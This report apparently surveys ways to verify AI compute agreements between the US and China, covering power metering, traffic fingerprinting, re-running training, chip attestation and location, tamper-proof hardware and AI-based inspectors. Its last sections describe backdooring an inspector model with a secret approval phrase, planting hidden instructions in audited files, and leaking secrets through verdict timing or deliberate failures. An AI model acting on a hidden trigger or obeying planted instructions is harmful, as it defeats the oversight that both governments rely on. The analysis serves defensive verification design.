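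One false alarm is not enough to estimate the rate reliably. But if every chip in a 10,000-chip cluster set off false alarms that often, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and focus on alarms from many chips at once, which a large training run would set off.

The method also depends on the quality of the original recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the software raised an alarm during 99.97% of later idle time, so the mistake was obvious. A more dangerous error was leaving idle time out of the recordings that taught the software what to expect but including it in those that set the alarm level. The software then raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. Inspectors can guard against this by running some known training and checking that the software flags it, although Kimpson found that this check does not expose every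 faulty recording.

Close monitoring is more likely to expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a neural network's design and even its parameters. A slow meter on the building's power supply reveals much less to a rival. If governments want the precision of a probe on each chip, they will probably need to keep the raw readings inside a secure system that reports only the conclusions.

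### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

Data cables can provide more specific evidence than power cables because they carry the inputs and results of the work. The network layer that Baker and colleagues describe would ideally record what passes between individual chips. Installing taps there would be very difficult, because the fastest links are proprietary and manufacturers package AI chips together with their memory. Taps between servers are more practical but miss part of the traffic. Data between servers can still flow at about 100 gigabytes per second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The taps could therefore save only random samples, and nobody has worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code.

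Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to record traffic at the edge of the cluster instead. Their design develops an idea that Harack and colleagues had called a digital perimeter. It relies on hashes, the cryptographic fingerprints that also make activity records tamper-evident. The scheme works as follows:

1. **Close the perimeter.** All data entering or leaving the cluster passes through a gateway. Physical monitoring of the site ensures that there is no other connection.
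2. **Standardize the traffic.** The gateway rewrites technical details that do not affect a message's content and sends the data on a fixed schedule. Where it needs random numbers, each government commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.
3. **Take the fingerprint.** The gateway calculates a hash of the content and sends only the hash to the inspecting state. Both governments note the time it arrives.
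4. **Keep the originals.** The inspected state stores the data itself for as long as the agreement requires.
5. **Issue challenges.** Inspectors later choose hashes at random, and the inspected state delivers the matching data to a secure facility. If anyone has altered the data, its hash will no longer match.
6. **Compare the data with the declared work.** Computers in the facility repeat the declared computation on the recorded input and check that it produces the recorded output. The inspectors learn the result without reading the data.

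The main advantage is that neither government has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Each supplies some of the components and monitors the rest through optical splitters, passive devices that divide the light in a fiber into two copies. This lets the inspected state confirm that only hashes leave the gateway, and the inspecting state confirm that nobody has changed them.

Inspectors can also work with a small sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and they check *k* records at random, then:

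**chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ**

If one record in a thousand is false, inspectors who check 3,200 records have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the total volume of traffic. If only one in ten thousand is false, the same number of checks gives them a chance of about 27%, and they would need about 32,000 checks to get back to 96%.

The scheme reveals little to a rival, but it requires the inspected state to keep a complete copy of the cluster's traffic, including customers' conversations. That archive would be an obvious target for spies. Storing it for a shorter period would reduce the danger but give inspectors less time to issue challenges.

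The gateway's most important limitation is that it records only what crosses the perimeter, not what happens inside. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the cluster, and they acknowledge that other methods must detect the work itself. The scheme therefore suits some thresholds better than others. A secret model is of little use to its owner's armed forces if it can never leave the building. But automated researchers could spend months improving a model inside the perimeter while sending out very little, and the inspecting state might regard that as the most dangerous activity.

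Another gap arises because rerunning a language model on the same input can produce a different output, due to small differences in rounding. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatch, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate leaves about 0.1 bits of information per token unverifiable. For a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, this adds up to about 40 megabits per second, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that produces identical results every time would reduce the gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such software in 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed.

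Nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits. They point out that other researchers have built hardware that performs similar rewriting at full speed, so speed is probably a smaller obstacle than keeping the perimeter closed.

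### Re-running samples of declared work

Jia and colleagues suggested in 2021 that developers could prove they had trained a model by letting others repeat parts of the training. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* applied this approach to enforcing rules on large training runs. The developer declares its code and data and saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors pick a random interval, repeat the training from the saved copy at its start, and check whether the result approximately matches the next saved copy.

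The computing required depends on how much the inspectors want to be sure of. If the developer in the earlier example divided its run of 3×10²⁵ operations into 1,000 intervals and misreported 5% of them, a sample of 60 would give inspectors about a 95% chance of including a false one, as in the chip count. Repeating those 60 intervals would occupy 600 H100s for 90 days at the original utilization. This is only 6% of the original work, but the two rivals would still have to build and guard a substantial facility together.

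A match shows that the declared steps lead to the declared result. Baker and colleagues explain that inspectors also need evidence that the developer carried out those steps, because a developer might be able to construct a convincing record without doing the work. Researchers have proposed further tests, but it is not yet clear which would be sufficient.

Power metering and re-running declared work cover each other's main omissions. A successful re-run does not show whether the same chips did other work, which a meter can help detect. Kimpson and colleagues assume in their power study that the declared work took place and examine only how much more there could have been. Together, the two methods could clear up a false alarm about a busy data center by showing that its declared work was real and accounted for most of its energy use, but neither would help inspectors find a hidden site.

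Re-running would take place in a neutral data center like the one Harack and colleagues describe. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state provide and operate the computers, so that it can trust the results. The inspected state would control the surrounding room, block outside communication, and check people as they left. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

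Hardware differences add to the difficulty. American inspectors who wanted to rerun work done on Chinese chips would have to use the same chips, which they might not trust, or convert the code to run on their own. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that simulating an AI chip in software costs roughly 10,000 times as much as using the real one. A mismatch would also weaken the power check. Kimpson and colleagues' figure of 0.34 for the unexplained share assumes that the two sides' chips differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. For chips from different manufacturers, they consider a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which raises the share to about 0.54.

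Governments could test much of this at a small scale before they negotiate. Cankaya and colleagues think one server running a model, one gateway and one server to check the results would be enough for a representative demonstration. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and organized attempts to defeat the equipment. Such trials would be especially useful if American and Chinese engineers ran them together, since each government will want to know how the instruments perform against the other's best specialists.

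## Reporting built into the chips

Features built into a chip can record its memory and instructions, whereas power meters and network recorders show its work only indirectly. Baker and colleagues think these features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method they examine. Some are already common because customers want them for cybersecurity. The main difficulty is that the inspecting state has to trust the chip itself.

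### How a signed report works

A modern AI chip contains a private key, a secret number paired with a public key that anyone may have. The chip uses the private key to sign a message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm which chip signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Engineers call this attestation. A full report on a chip's activity would take five steps:

1. **Start-up.** The chip loads only firmware (its built-in control software) that carries the manufacturer's signature.
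2. **Challenge.** The inspecting state sends a random number, so the operator cannot reuse an old report.
3. **Statement.** The chip signs that number together with its identity and a fingerprint of the software it is running.
4. **Usage record.** As work proceeds, the chip adds signed entries for the code and data it loads.
5. **Check.** The inspecting state verifies the signatures and compares the report with the chip registry and the declared work.

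*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes efforts by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, to document a model's training in this way. Petrie and Aarne expect such software to be fairly quick to deploy but probably not secure against a sophisticated attacker with physical access to the chip. For example, an attacker can disturb the chip's voltage as it checks the firmware's signature, so that the chip accepts altered firmware.

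An operator who extracted a chip's private key could also sign false reports on any computer, as Scher and Thiergart warn in the case of location. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead. The method recognized up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. It would detect reports signed on another computer with a copied key, but not false reports produced by firmware on the right chip.

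Chips could use signed messages for three purposes, which are at very different stages of development.

| Function | What the other side learns | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Roughly where a chip is | In commercial use |
| Usage reporting | What a chip computed, or how much | Early software exists, but confidential automatic checks need research |
| Limits and licenses | That a chip cannot break a certain rule | Firmware could support simple versions, but secure ones need new hardware |

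### Location from timed replies

The most promising way to locate a chip, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, is to measure how long it takes to answer. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message and times the chip's signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light:

**distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Suppose an owner has registered a chip in Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore receives its reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 300,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Light in optical fiber travels about a third more slowly, so the chip is probably within 500 kilometers, but inspectors could rely on the 500-kilometer limit only if they had ruled out a faster radio link.

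An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that the key is still inside the chip. A slow reply proves little because the message may have taken an indirect route, so a government that treated slow replies as violations would have many false alarms.

Several landmarks together can narrow the area where a chip could be. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of a cloud machine in which reply times ruled out nine of 11 false locations around the world and were consistent with the true one. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy. Each rival would want landmarks it trusted near the other's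 data centers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a protocol that still works when an attacker controls some of the landmarks, and suggests putting landmarks on satellites.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports legislation on the subject, puts the median accuracy of location verification at about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles at best. Either is usually enough to identify the country but not to tell neighboring data centers apart. The location also does not show who is using the chip, and a foreign customer may be renting it remotely.

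Some imprecision in the reported locations is useful for deterrence. Exact addresses would give a rival a list of targets, while approximate locations would still let it compare the number of chips in each region with the registry. Locations, like chip counts, do not show what the chips are doing.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced a location tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US. The software estimates chips' locations from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use the results to show American export officials where their chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin,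 2026) reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite worldwide. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News reports that the tool supports signed reports only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that engineers have demonstrated timed replies on the older H100, so part of this gap may be due to software.

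The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. As of December 4, the Act was not yet law.

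The chip industry has given mixed signals about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

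Timed replies are only one option in the bill. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead, and that owners could move smuggled chips before a visit they expected. The department would have up to a year to set the requirement. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, also written in support, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (restricting where a chip will work).

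The Act would do little for mutual observation. It covers chips sent abroad, so American data centers would not have to report to anyone. One of the accompanying bills would bar the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, keeping the chips with the best reporting features out of legal Chinese data centers. Tracking could help Washington notice smuggled chips and so reduce missed detections, but it would give Beijing no new evidence about American projects.

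China has treated tracking as a security threat. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for location features in chips, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors or kill switches. People in the server trade also told reporters that some shipments of American AI chips contained hidden trackers, usually in the packaging. According to the trade site I-Connect007, China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

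### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Location software was designed to catch smugglers, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware meant to satisfy two governments that distrust each other. The design, called FlexHEG, puts each AI chip or group of chips in a secure enclosure with a small additional chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to and from the AI chip pass through this processor, which checks them and signs a certificate. A certificate could confirm, without giving the exact number, that training a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

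The enclosure protects both chips from physical interference. In one version, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and drilling into it changes its electrical properties. The device then erases its keys and can destroy the AI chip with a surge of voltage. A simpler version only leaves evidence of tampering for inspectors to find. Both versions have to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts for one recent Nvidia chip.

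Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, though they cannot estimate the cost per device. The cost matters because a large training run needs thousands of chips. Verification requires only that nobody could open many enclosures without leaving traces.

The guarantee processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so its designers could publish the design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. It could check that the AI chip's reports are accurate by repeating a random part of the chip's calculations. A Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, and a guarantee processor with 1/192 of the chip's computing power could double-check the calculations of one unit.

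To count the operations behind a model, the processors would have to work together:

1. Each processor keeps a list of the chips whose work has influenced its data and the number of operations each has performed.
2. When it sends data to another chip, it attaches the list.
3. The receiving processor merges the two lists and keeps the higher number for each chip.

Listing each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept a single total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, A would record 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

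A developer might still save a half-trained model, restart the chips and load the model as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect outside data, or that the processor accept it only after a delay. They estimate that if each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations and data had to wait three months, reaching 10²⁷ in successive runs would take at least 30 months. The count could also miss failed attempts whose results never reach another chip, including some of the experiments that compute declarations leave out.

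An intelligence recursion would be harder to certify. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a processor can separate permitted from forbidden work only if the computations differ. It cannot distinguish a model searching for software flaws to repair them from one searching for flaws to exploit them. It might also fail to distinguish a model writing code for the next AI system from one writing code for a bank.

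Automatic checks could also mistake permitted work for a violation, and the developer might not want to reveal that work to show that the alarm was false. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer instead write a different, harmless program that sets off the same alarm. This would show that the check can raise false alarms, but not that this particular alarm was false.

### Limits, licenses and who controls them

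The same hardware could also enforce rules. It could stop training above a set number of operations, let a chip exchange data only with an approved group of chips, or require a license that expires. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware could add simple licenses to existing chips, with help from the manufacturers.

Enforcement could prevent a violation that reporting would reveal too late. But whoever issues the licenses could also shut down a rival's data centers without a cyberattack or missile strike. A government that fears sabotage would probably not accept this if only its rival had that power.

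Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that changes to the rules require signatures from at least *k* of *n* parties. If the US and China were the only parties and both had to sign, neither could impose a new rule alone. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips could stop working unless they receive an update regularly, such as every three months. Together, these provisions would let either government halt every covered chip by refusing to sign. With five parties and three signatures required, a single refusal would not block an update, but each rival would worry about how the other three might vote. Chips that only report would avoid this problem.

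Even strict enforcement would not bind a country that makes its own chips, since it could resume production without the special hardware. Petrie and colleagues modeled when a country would be tempted to do so, and found that an agreement could hold if quick detection kept a violator's chance of winning the race to 75% or less, an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar limit. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, then breaking it is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. A government that expected permanent dominance would value winning far more, and would then have too little reason to comply.

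### How soon the hardware could be ready

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a program begun in December 2026 would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034.

Adding the hardware to existing machines would be faster. The guarantee processor could replace a server's network card, which already handles traffic between servers. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then begin installing it. A processor added this way would be easier to detach from the AI chip than a built-in one, so it would depend more on the enclosure.

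Much of the system does not exist yet. Petrie and colleagues call for an open design for the guarantee processor, methods for certifying how a developer trained a model, and software that checks compliance without exposing the work. They also propose adapting seals and cameras to make existing chips tamper-evident, and examining whether processors already inside those chips could do part of the job.

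### Distrust and joint design

China has reason to worry that American chips could leak secrets or contain a hidden off switch if installed in Chinese data centers, and could send Beijing false reports if installed in American ones. Washington would have the same doubts about reports from Chinese-made chips.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that experts from both sides jointly review the design documents and source code and question every choice that lacks a clear justification. The experts would then destructively inspect a random sample of finished components to check that they match the documents. If someone had altered 1% of the processors, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered processor. The experts would still have to recognize the alteration, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its published design as an open problem. Sampling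 also cannot reveal a flaw one side has hidden in the shared design, because every chip would match the documents.

Another option is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept a result when two agree. A single dishonest supplier could not then falsify a report, though Petrie and Aarne warn that each extra processor is another component that someone could use to sabotage the chip. Joint design also conflicts with current practice, since makers of secure enclosures often rely on keeping their defenses secret. Sharing the plans would help each government find weaknesses in its own devices, but it would also help each learn how to open its rival's.

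Signed reports depend on cryptography as well as hardware. If someone could forge a chip's signature mathematically, an intact enclosure would offer no protection. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so their statement does not show that the weaknesses extend to the signatures AI chips use. They said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards, which were designed to resist quantum computers. Petrie and Aarne had already recommended quantum-resistant signatures for rule updates. Designers would also be wise to make the signature method replaceable, because a chip may stay in service for years.

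Better signatures cannot cover older chips or the chips that Chinese companies make for use in China. Koopmanschap and Barten note that older chips lack built-in security and that outside instruments might cover them, though perhaps not in every case. Neither Nvidia's software nor the Chip Security Act would add reporting to the Chinese chips. That would require the Chinese government to mandate reporting and the US government to trust the results.

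The number of chips outside any reporting system could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that attribute 1.12 million AI chips to China but not to a particular company. Most may be in ordinary use, but if a tenth of them matched the H100, that tenth could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 26 days at 40% utilization. A government could send true signed reports from chips at declared sites while doing forbidden work on chips that don't report.

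## AI systems as inspectors

A chip can report how much it has computed, but the report may not show whether a model was writing code for the next AI system or for a bank. A human expert could find out by reading the code, but would also learn the laboratory's methods. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose having an AI system analyze code and commands at the site instead. It would then issue either a report that protects confidential material or a simple compliance verdict. Ideally, the inspecting state would learn only whether the facility was creating new destabilizing models.

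Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people cannot do this as easily because they might accidentally pick up or leak secrets. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible and give it one paragraph, so most of the detail comes from other researchers. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google, proposes using a capable AI model as a trusted intermediary between parties that want an answer without revealing their data to each other. The parties would restrict what enters and leaves the model, which would keep no memory of the exchange.

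### What an inspection would require

Both governments first have to accept the same model. Each will want to examine its weights and test it, which rules out either side's secret models. An openly published model is the obvious choice, but it may be less capable. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes the closest working prototype, which can use either a small open model inside a sealed machine or a stronger commercial model running elsewhere. Rowstron tested the commercial model because it gave better results, but this meant sending the inspected party's data to an outside company. A government would be very unlikely to allow that for a secret project.

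The model must then run on a sealed machine. Rowstron's design uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents secret and attests that it is running the program both parties agreed on. Rivals would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes placing three small computer clusters in a guarded room at the inspected data center, so that inspection does not rely on any one machine. The inspected state would trust one cluster, the inspecting state another, and a third party the last. Optical splitters would send the same data to all three clusters, and an answer could leave the room only if all three produced it.

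This arrangement requires the same model to give the same answer on different machines. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that a checker can exactly reproduce the output of modern software for running models, given certain details of how the original computation ran. People and instruments outside the model have to check the room's seal, because the model cannot confirm for itself that the room is secure. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) points out that an AI agent's only information about its surroundings is the evidence someone gives it.

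The inspected state also has to show that the inspector is seeing everything relevant. In Rowstron's prototype, the inspected party supplies a list of its files with a hash of each before the first question, and the audit stops if a file later changes. This shows that nobody altered the listed files, but a laboratory could still leave its most important project off the list. Cankaya would instead draw the inspector's material at random from recordings of the data center's network traffic, so the inspected state could not choose what to submit.

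The two governments also have to agree in advance on the wording of the questions. An inspecting state that could ask anything could extract a secret binary key by asking whether the first digit was 1, then asking about the second digit, and so on. Rowstron limits this by allowing about 40 questions per session and only four answers: true, false, unsure and error. Each answer reveals at most two bits, so a session reveals at most about 80 bits. That is too little to extract a 256-bit encryption key, but four sessions could be enough, so a treaty would also need to limit the total number of answers.

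The inspector's output must then pass through a filter that blocks everything except the permitted answers. Arms control researchers have built comparable devices for nuclear warheads. Cankaya describes two, CIVET and TRIS, which analyze a warhead's radiation without showing inspectors the sensitive measurements. Researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that nuclear rivals could both trust. But Cankaya says they have failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips, which are far simpler than a machine that runs a large language model.

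Finally, someone has to destroy whatever the inspector has learned. Cankaya suggests filling a machine's memory with random data and then having the machine return random samples of that data. If the data fill the whole memory, no room remains for the old contents. For a group of AI servers, this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives. It is still unclear how much data could stay hidden in spare drive capacity that nobody can erase. The inspected state could reduce this risk by keeping the hardware on its own territory permanently.

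### How much a verdict can reveal

The number of possible answers sets an upper limit on what the inspecting state can learn:

**maximum information in bits = number of verdicts × log₂(number of possible answers)**

A daily yes-or-no verdict conveys at most 365 bits a year from one site, or about 46 bytes. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, contains 8 trillion bits, so nobody could steal its weights through these verdicts. The verdicts would usually convey less than the limit because most would be predictable. If a site passes on 99% of days, each verdict conveys about 0.08 bits on average, which adds up to about 29 bits a year.

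A written report, the other output that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, is much riskier than a verdict. At up to 17 bits per token, a 500-token report could carry 8,500 bits, as much as 23 years of daily verdicts. The model might also leak secrets by accident. In experiments reported in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), software recovered four-digit secrets from a model's ordinary responses 82% of the time, even though the model refused to reveal them when asked directly. More capable models leaked more.

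The 365-bit limit applies only if the machine reveals nothing beyond the content of its verdicts. If a compromised machine could send each verdict at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, its choice of moment could add about ten bits per verdict, raising the annual maximum to about 4,000 bits. Cankaya proposes having the inspected state's equipment forward the verdicts at times set by that equipment, while the inspecting state checks that nobody has changed them. A machine could also leak one bit by deliberately failing, so the governments would need to limit how many failures they tolerate.

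The number of bits leaked also doesn't measure how valuable they are. Cankaya warns that even fewer than ten leaked bits could matter, since the inspector would be working with model weights and training data. Daley points out that a series of simple compliance reports may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records. The rival could also store the reports and analyze them later with better AI. A government that agrees to daily verdicts therefore has to consider what they might reveal together as well as individually.

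### False alarms and appeals

Frequent verdicts also produce frequent mistakes. Suppose an inspector wrongly reports a violation on 1% of days at each compliant site. With 20 sites:

**20 sites × 365 days × 0.01 = 73 false alarms a year**

At least one site would raise a false alarm on about 18% of days. If the agreement treated each alarm as proof that a rival had crossed the threshold, the other government would have grounds for sabotage more than once a week. The agreement therefore needs an appeal step before any response.

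Rerunning the same model on the same files would not help an appeal, because if the results are exactly reproducible, the model will repeat its mistake. The appeal needs a different model or human reviewers. If a second model wrongly upheld 5% of the false alarms, fewer than four a year would remain after appeal. Requiring both models to agree would also miss more violations. If each model recognizes 90% of violations and their errors are independent, the two together will confirm only 81%.

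Governments could also wait for repeated alarms. If errors were independent from day to day, a compliant site would have a one-in-a-million chance of raising alarms on three given consecutive days. But a harmless project that looks suspicious on Monday will probably still look suspicious on Tuesday.

Rowstron's prototype logs the inspector's full reasoning and encrypts the log so that only the inspected party can open it. To appeal a false alarm, the inspected state could show the relevant log to a panel that both governments had chosen, without opening its other files. The state might still refuse if the log contained important secrets, which would leave the alarm unresolved.

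Cankaya argues that the two governments must agree in advance on how to increase disclosure and investigation after an alarm until they attribute it to either a technical error or malice. The agreement will soon collapse if the inspecting state treats every error as deliberate, but the threat of detection will no longer deter violations if the inspected state can blame every alarm on a malfunction. A violator could exploit this, since reviewers who have dismissed 70 false alarms may be quick to dismiss the next alarm.

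### Evidence from prototypes

Rowstron tested the prototype on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. One AI system asked another questions about each paper. The second system could read the code but could give only the four permitted answers. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. When Rowstron paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the system correctly answered "no" every time it was asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether the code had produced the paper's results.

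Three other questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, were more subjective. The choice of paper should have made little difference to these, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed between the two rounds. Rowstron found that the changed answers seemed to be borderline cases. A question such as "Is this laboratory close to an intelligence recursion?" would probably have many borderline cases too, so treaty inspectors would do better to ask about specific activities.

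A codebase that belongs to a different paper is also easy to recognize. More impressively, when Rowstron audited a draft of *Agentic Witnessing* itself, the system detected that the draft described limits on the number of questions, but the code did not yet contain them. Nobody in these tests was trying to deceive the inspector, though, and Rowstron only simulated the sealed hardware.

Other projects have tested parts of the idea. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's Claude used measurements such as power use and temperature to judge whether a computer was training a model or running one. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of one of its Gemini models on confidential questions inside a protected environment, with partners that included Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The partners wanted to keep the questions from leaking into later training. The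 arrangement is useful practice in protecting both sides' secrets, but the partners were cooperating and had much less reason to attack the system than rival governments would.

Daley cites a study of minimal disclosure that measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrowly defined verification tasks. This supports a central assumption of the proposal, that engineers can measure and reduce what a check reveals. Daley also defines a stronger requirement, "filterability", which means that the answer about compliance can be separated from all other information and that the inspected state can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley says the study does not establish filterability for a whole verification regime facing a hostile state. Safeguards on inspections also cannot limit what a rival infers from its own intelligence.

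### Whether the check could be zero-knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. With such a proof, the inspecting state would not need an inspector with access to its rival's secrets. Researchers can already produce these proofs for some fixed mathematical claims. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a secret model achieves a stated score, such as a certain loss, on a public text. The auditor learns nothing more about the model's weights and can check the proof without matching the developer's computing power. China could use such a proof to confirm an American model's score, but not that the US had submitted its best model.

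Creating the proofs takes far more computation than running the model. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had correctly processed 2,048 tokens, a task the chip could normally do in under a second. At that rate, proving that an inspector had read a million tokens of code would take the chip about four and a half days. Cankaya therefore prefers the guarded room for now and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a later replacement.

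Some inspections also depend on something outside the computation, such as an expert's opinion or a laboratory measurement. Earlier research had shown that a check cannot always be quick in such cases. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, asked whether it could at least be private if the checker took as long as the original computation. They proved that, in general, it cannot. The main idea is as follows:

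1. Imagine an enormous table of random zeros and ones. The prover claims that one row contains only zeros and wants to keep secret which row it is.
2. A cheat could pick any row and send exactly the messages that an honest prover would send if that row contained only zeros.
3. The checker cannot detect the cheat from the messages, so it has to look up entries in that row of the real table.
4. To look up an entry, the checker has to know which row to look in, and that is the secret.

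A company that wants to verify a secret drug molecule has the same problem, because a laboratory cannot test the molecule without a sample. The result also applies to debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

The proof shows that no method can keep every such claim private, but many particular claims may still be safe to check, because real code is not a table of random digits. If the two governments agree on a fixed inspector model, its verdict on a set of files is an ordinary mathematical claim, which they can prove in zero knowledge if they pay for the computing. The limit matters when the verdict also depends on a human specialist or a power meter.

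Chiesa and colleagues also found that the check can still be both quick and zero-knowledge if whoever supplies the outside judgment signs each answer cryptographically. A laboratory could sign its test results, for example, and trusted hardware could sign an AI model's answers. But the signer sees the questions, and both sides must trust it to sign only genuine answers and protect its signing key. Two companies could hire a respected laboratory, but the US and China would have to find a person or machine that both trusted with military secrets, which is much the same problem that the guarded room is meant to solve.

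### Whether rivals could trust the inspector

A government that helped train the AI inspector could teach it to approve any files containing a secret phrase. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because the testers would not know the phrase. Running the model on three machines would not help, since all three would return the same wrong verdict.

Each government could supply its own model instead. If an alarm required both models to agree, the inspected state's model could block every alarm. If one model were enough, the inspecting state could use its own to create a pretext for sabotage. Under Cankaya's rule for the three machines, a disagreement blocks the verdict and starts an investigation. Applying this rule to models from different countries would at least stop either government from deciding the result alone. But even without manipulation, the models could disagree on borderline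 cases and cause many investigations.

The inspected state can also attack an honest inspector by hiding instructions in its files, such as an order to ignore errors. Rowstron acknowledges that the prototype cannot prevent this, because the inspector has to read the files. Rowstron's reply is that the inspected party must plant the text before the audit begins, and that the signed record preserves evidence of what the inspector read. This evidence may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it is less likely to deter a government, which could practice on its own copy of the inspector until the trick worked and would then have little reason to let anyone see the files.

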